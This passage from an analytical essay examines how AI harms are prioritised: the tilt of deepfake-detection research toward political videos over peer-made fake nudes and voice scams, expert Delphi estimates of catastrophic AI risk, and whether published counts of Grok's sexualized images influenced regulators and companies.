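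Anyone who divides a budget between two harms is implicitly weighing them against each other, even without a common scale. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of people affected, the severity and the duration separately, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. Readers who prefer a different weight can then see whether it would change the ranking.

### Did deepfake researchers prepare for the wrong threat?

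Research on detecting deepfakes is a useful test of whether researchers focus on the threats that cause the most harm. Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Forty-nine, including surveys and watermarking studies, were not tied to a particular threat. The other 389 were spread very unevenly across threats.

| Threat | Papers | Share of 389 |
|---|---|---|
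| Face-swap and talking-head videos of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned voices and other fake audio | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images made by peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spread through private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Raza argues that the field prepared for deepfake videos that would swing elections, while the harm came from fake nudes and voice scams. One reason is that researchers tend to work on problems that have test data. Of 13 widely used datasets, ten consist of manipulated faces like those in political deepfakes, three are audio-visual, and none contains fake sexual images made by the victims' peers. Researchers can share videos of celebrities fairly freely, but they can't share sexual images of private individuals in the same way, and they can't collect CSAM at all. Political deepfakes also get more news coverage per case, which attracts funding.

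Classification errors can't easily explain an imbalance this large. Software sorted the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, and Raza did not check its accuracy against a hand-labelled sample. But the software assigned low confidence to only about 34 papers. Even if it had wrongly placed all 34 in the public-figure category, that category's share would still be 62%. Raza's own, stricter check lowers the share to roughly half.

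A more serious problem is that the category covers more than its name suggests. It normally includes any paper whose main test uses one of the standard face-swap datasets, and some of those show paid actors. A method that detects a swapped face on an actor might also work on a school pupil, but Raza found no paper that tested whether detectors also work on sexual images of private people, so we don't know whether the 276 papers help these people. The collection also has few papers from conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where research on image abuse is more likely to appear.

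The count also covers only detection, which may be the wrong tool for this harm. A girl who never posed for a nude picture already knows that it is fake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, similarly notes that child sexual abuse material is harmful even when everyone knows AI made it. Research on removing images, or on closing nudify apps, may be more useful to victims. Raza partly recognises this by proposing, among other things, software that helps a victim find and report copies without the images leaving her device.

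Raza's evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on research. It combines videos found by the Internet Watch Foundation, complaints to the FBI, entries in the AI Incident Database, surveys of victims and well-known cases. These sources use different units, and some don't match the threats they are meant to represent. The Foundation's count covers child sexual abuse videos made by offenders of all kinds, not only classmates, and a count of videos can't show that peer-made images have the most victims. Raza gives "thousands of victims" for a 2024 school deepfake crisis in South Korea, but one of the two news reports cited has a headline figure of 799 students and 31 teachers. Raza also puts reported losses from fraud using synthetic media in the billions, but the FBI's total for all AI-related complaints in 2025 was $893 million.

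The comparison also holds political deepfakes to a higher standard than fraud, because it counts every complaint to the FBI as harm but counts a political video only if it decisively changed an election. This excludes fakes that humiliated a candidate or misled a million voters without changing the result. Raza also limits the claim to video, which excludes the best-known deepfake that may have affected an election, an audio recording released shortly before Slovakia's 2023 vote.

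Even a perfect record of past harm would not settle what researchers should study next. Raza accepts that a quiet election year in 2024 doesn't rule out trouble in 2028, and the evidence from 2024 is thin. Raza names five major elections (in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union) that no deepfake video is known to have decided. Even if each election had independently had a 45% chance of being decided by a deepfake, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them was. Detectors can also take years to develop, so researchers who waited for a disaster would start too late.

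Research might also have prevented the harm. Raza replies that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught most of the known fakes, that platforms' reports don't show detectors in wide use, and that nobody has produced a record of fakes that detectors suppressed. This is a good answer to the idea that detectors protected the 2024 elections, but it doesn't show that they would be useless against better fakes.

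A narrower version of Raza's argument is convincing. When one problem has 276 papers and another has only one, the next paper on the neglected problem will probably add more, provided that it is feasible. That is a reason to move some effort to the neglected problem, even without knowing exactly how many victims each threat has.

### Measured harms and catastrophes without a track record

The same dispute is sharper when the future threat is a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues surveyed their experts in a Delphi study, with three rounds between September and November 2025. In each round, experts could see the others' ratings and reasons and revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

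| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five remained above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The study didn't define these safeguards in detail, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

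The mean scores can't support a detailed ranking of risks because they treat the five levels as evenly spaced, although "substantial" harm means up to 99 casualties and "severe" harm extends to a million deaths. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 10,000 people, which is severe (level 4), and another has an even chance of being substantial (level 3) or catastrophic (level 5). Both have a mean of 4, but the second would kill at least 500,000 people on average.

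The experts' ranking of concerns also depended on the question they were asked. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth, compared with 20th by severity. Loss of a shared sense of reality was a top-three concern for 21.6% of them, the same share as dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

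People who would put measured harms first can argue that researchers can learn from them. After a company changes a chatbot or removes an app, researchers can check whether harm fell and adjust the next measure, but nobody can observe an AI-assisted pandemic that a safeguard prevented. They can also argue that real people are being harmed now and have a claim to help, while the probabilities of catastrophe are opinions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Such rankings also have a mixed record. In early 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the leading global risk over two years, and Raza cites this as an example of people expecting a deepfake disaster that didn't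 happen.

Those who would put catastrophes first reply that a track record would come only after a catastrophe. Society can learn by trial and error from bad chatbot replies, but not from an event that kills a large part of humanity. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma": acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected. Very low probabilities can also imply a large expected loss. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is equivalent to 80,000 expected deaths. The OECD's US reports on chatbots and self-harm covered four people in 2025, and a thousand times as many would be 4,000.

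That calculation is useful but sensitive to its inputs. The ranking depends on a severity weight for diffuse harms, which can't be obtained from surveys of victims, and on a probability for catastrophes, which can't be checked against experience. Five years without a catastrophe would not show whether the risk was 0.01% or 0.001%, yet the expected deaths differ tenfold. If a funder ranked everything on one list, a modest change in either number could move most of the budget. It would be more sensible to give each kind of harm its own budget and compare measures within it by cost and effect, though the split between budgets would still be a value judgement.

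The two groups also overlap more than the argument implies. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate for all online crime against Americans in 2025 is above the study's financial threshold for a catastrophe. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud is far below the threshold, but if losses count cumulatively, an average of $20 billion a year would reach it in five years without any single disaster. Some safeguards work against both kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues note that filters and other protections built into a general-purpose model can reduce many risks at once. A company that monitors conversations for planned attacks could also use similar systems to look for users in crisis.

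Choosing what to assess also sets priorities. The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' assessment concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops subjects the 2025 edition covered, such as bias and privacy. They chose this focus to complement other bodies' work and because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. They kept a section on AI-generated sexual images and fraud, where they note that limited data on prevalence and severity make it hard to design effective countermeasures. High uncertainty is a good reason to research a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk has a large burden.

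### Did the Grok estimates change anything?

The most important early decisions about Grok's sexualized outputs came before the estimate of 3 million was published, so the estimate did not prompt them. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* nevertheless says officials moved to enforce safety rules "following watchdog data".

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In its announcement, Ofcom (2026) refers to "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images but cites no estimate. By 15 January X had announced limits on editing pictures of real people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that the limits followed criticism from the British government and campaigners. The Center for Countering Digital Hate must have published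 its estimate of 3 million images on or after 15 January, because its study checked which images were still public that day.

Smaller counts were available in time. Computer Weekly reported Bouchaud's results alongside the news of Ofcom's investigation, and Genevieve Oh's hourly count also dates from early January. These may have added to the pressure. But the pictures were public, so anyone could see what Grok was doing without knowing how often.

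The European Commission is a harder case, because it opened its investigation on 26 January, when the larger estimates were becoming available. The Commission said in its announcement that the risks "seem to have materialised" (quoted in Mann, 2026, *EC probes Grok, X*). However, it had ordered X earlier that month to preserve documents about Grok, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*. The larger estimates may have strengthened the case for an investigation that was already likely. Showing that they had a greater influence would require internal documents or a formal decision that relied on them.

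Regulators also need evidence that these estimates don't provide. Ofcom has to decide whether X took proportionate steps to protect people in Britain from illegal content. The estimate of 3 million images can't settle that, because it was a worldwide total and the Center didn't assess consent. Ofcom therefore planned its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

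Simple tests can also reveal failures that a total can't. On the morning of 15 January, Grok could reportedly still produce pictures of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people shown had not consented. By 14 October, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom had narrowed the scope to illegal content but had made no provisional finding against X, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Estimates of scale could still matter if Ofcom finds a breach and has to set a fine.

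### Laws and company decisions

Individual cases seem to have influenced laws on fake nudes at least as much as estimates have. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz promoted the TAKE IT DOWN Act with the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her. The British government announced its plan to ban nudification tools in December 2025, before anyone had estimated the number of Grok's images. Ofcom has fined one nudification site, but for lacking robust age checks, which do little to protect the people depicted.

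UNICEF used its estimate of 1.2 million child victims to call on governments to criminalise AI-generated CSAM, developers to build in safeguards, and platforms to prevent the material from circulating. The number helped show that the problem was widespread, but the case for all three demands would have been much the same with 600,000 victims. An estimate has more influence on policy when it helps policymakers choose between measures, for example by showing whether most fakes come from a few large apps or many small ones.

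Reports for policymakers can also misstate what a figure measures. Bengio and colleagues write that 2.2% of people in a ten-country survey said someone had generated intimate images of them. That rate, from Umbach and colleagues, also counts sharing and threats. The rate for making deepfakes alone was 1.2%. A government that used the higher figure to plan services for people depicted in fakes could nearly double its estimate of the need.

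AI companies have mostly based release decisions on tests of what a model can do rather than on estimates of harm among users. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models without waiting for an attack, after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

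Diffuse harms fit poorly into such frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks risks that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". Growing dependence on a chatbot is neither instantaneous nor clearly irreversible, however many users it affects. OpenAI handles such problems through other policies. When it published its estimates of users in distress in October 2025, it also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The estimates may have contributed to that decision, but a lawsuit filed two months earlier by parents over their son's suicide may have prompted both the estimates and the tests.

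The clearest sign of influence is that Apple and Google acted on nudify apps in their app stores after the Tech Transparency Project contacted them. The headline featured the download total, but the companies could act because the researchers had identified particular apps and shown what they did.
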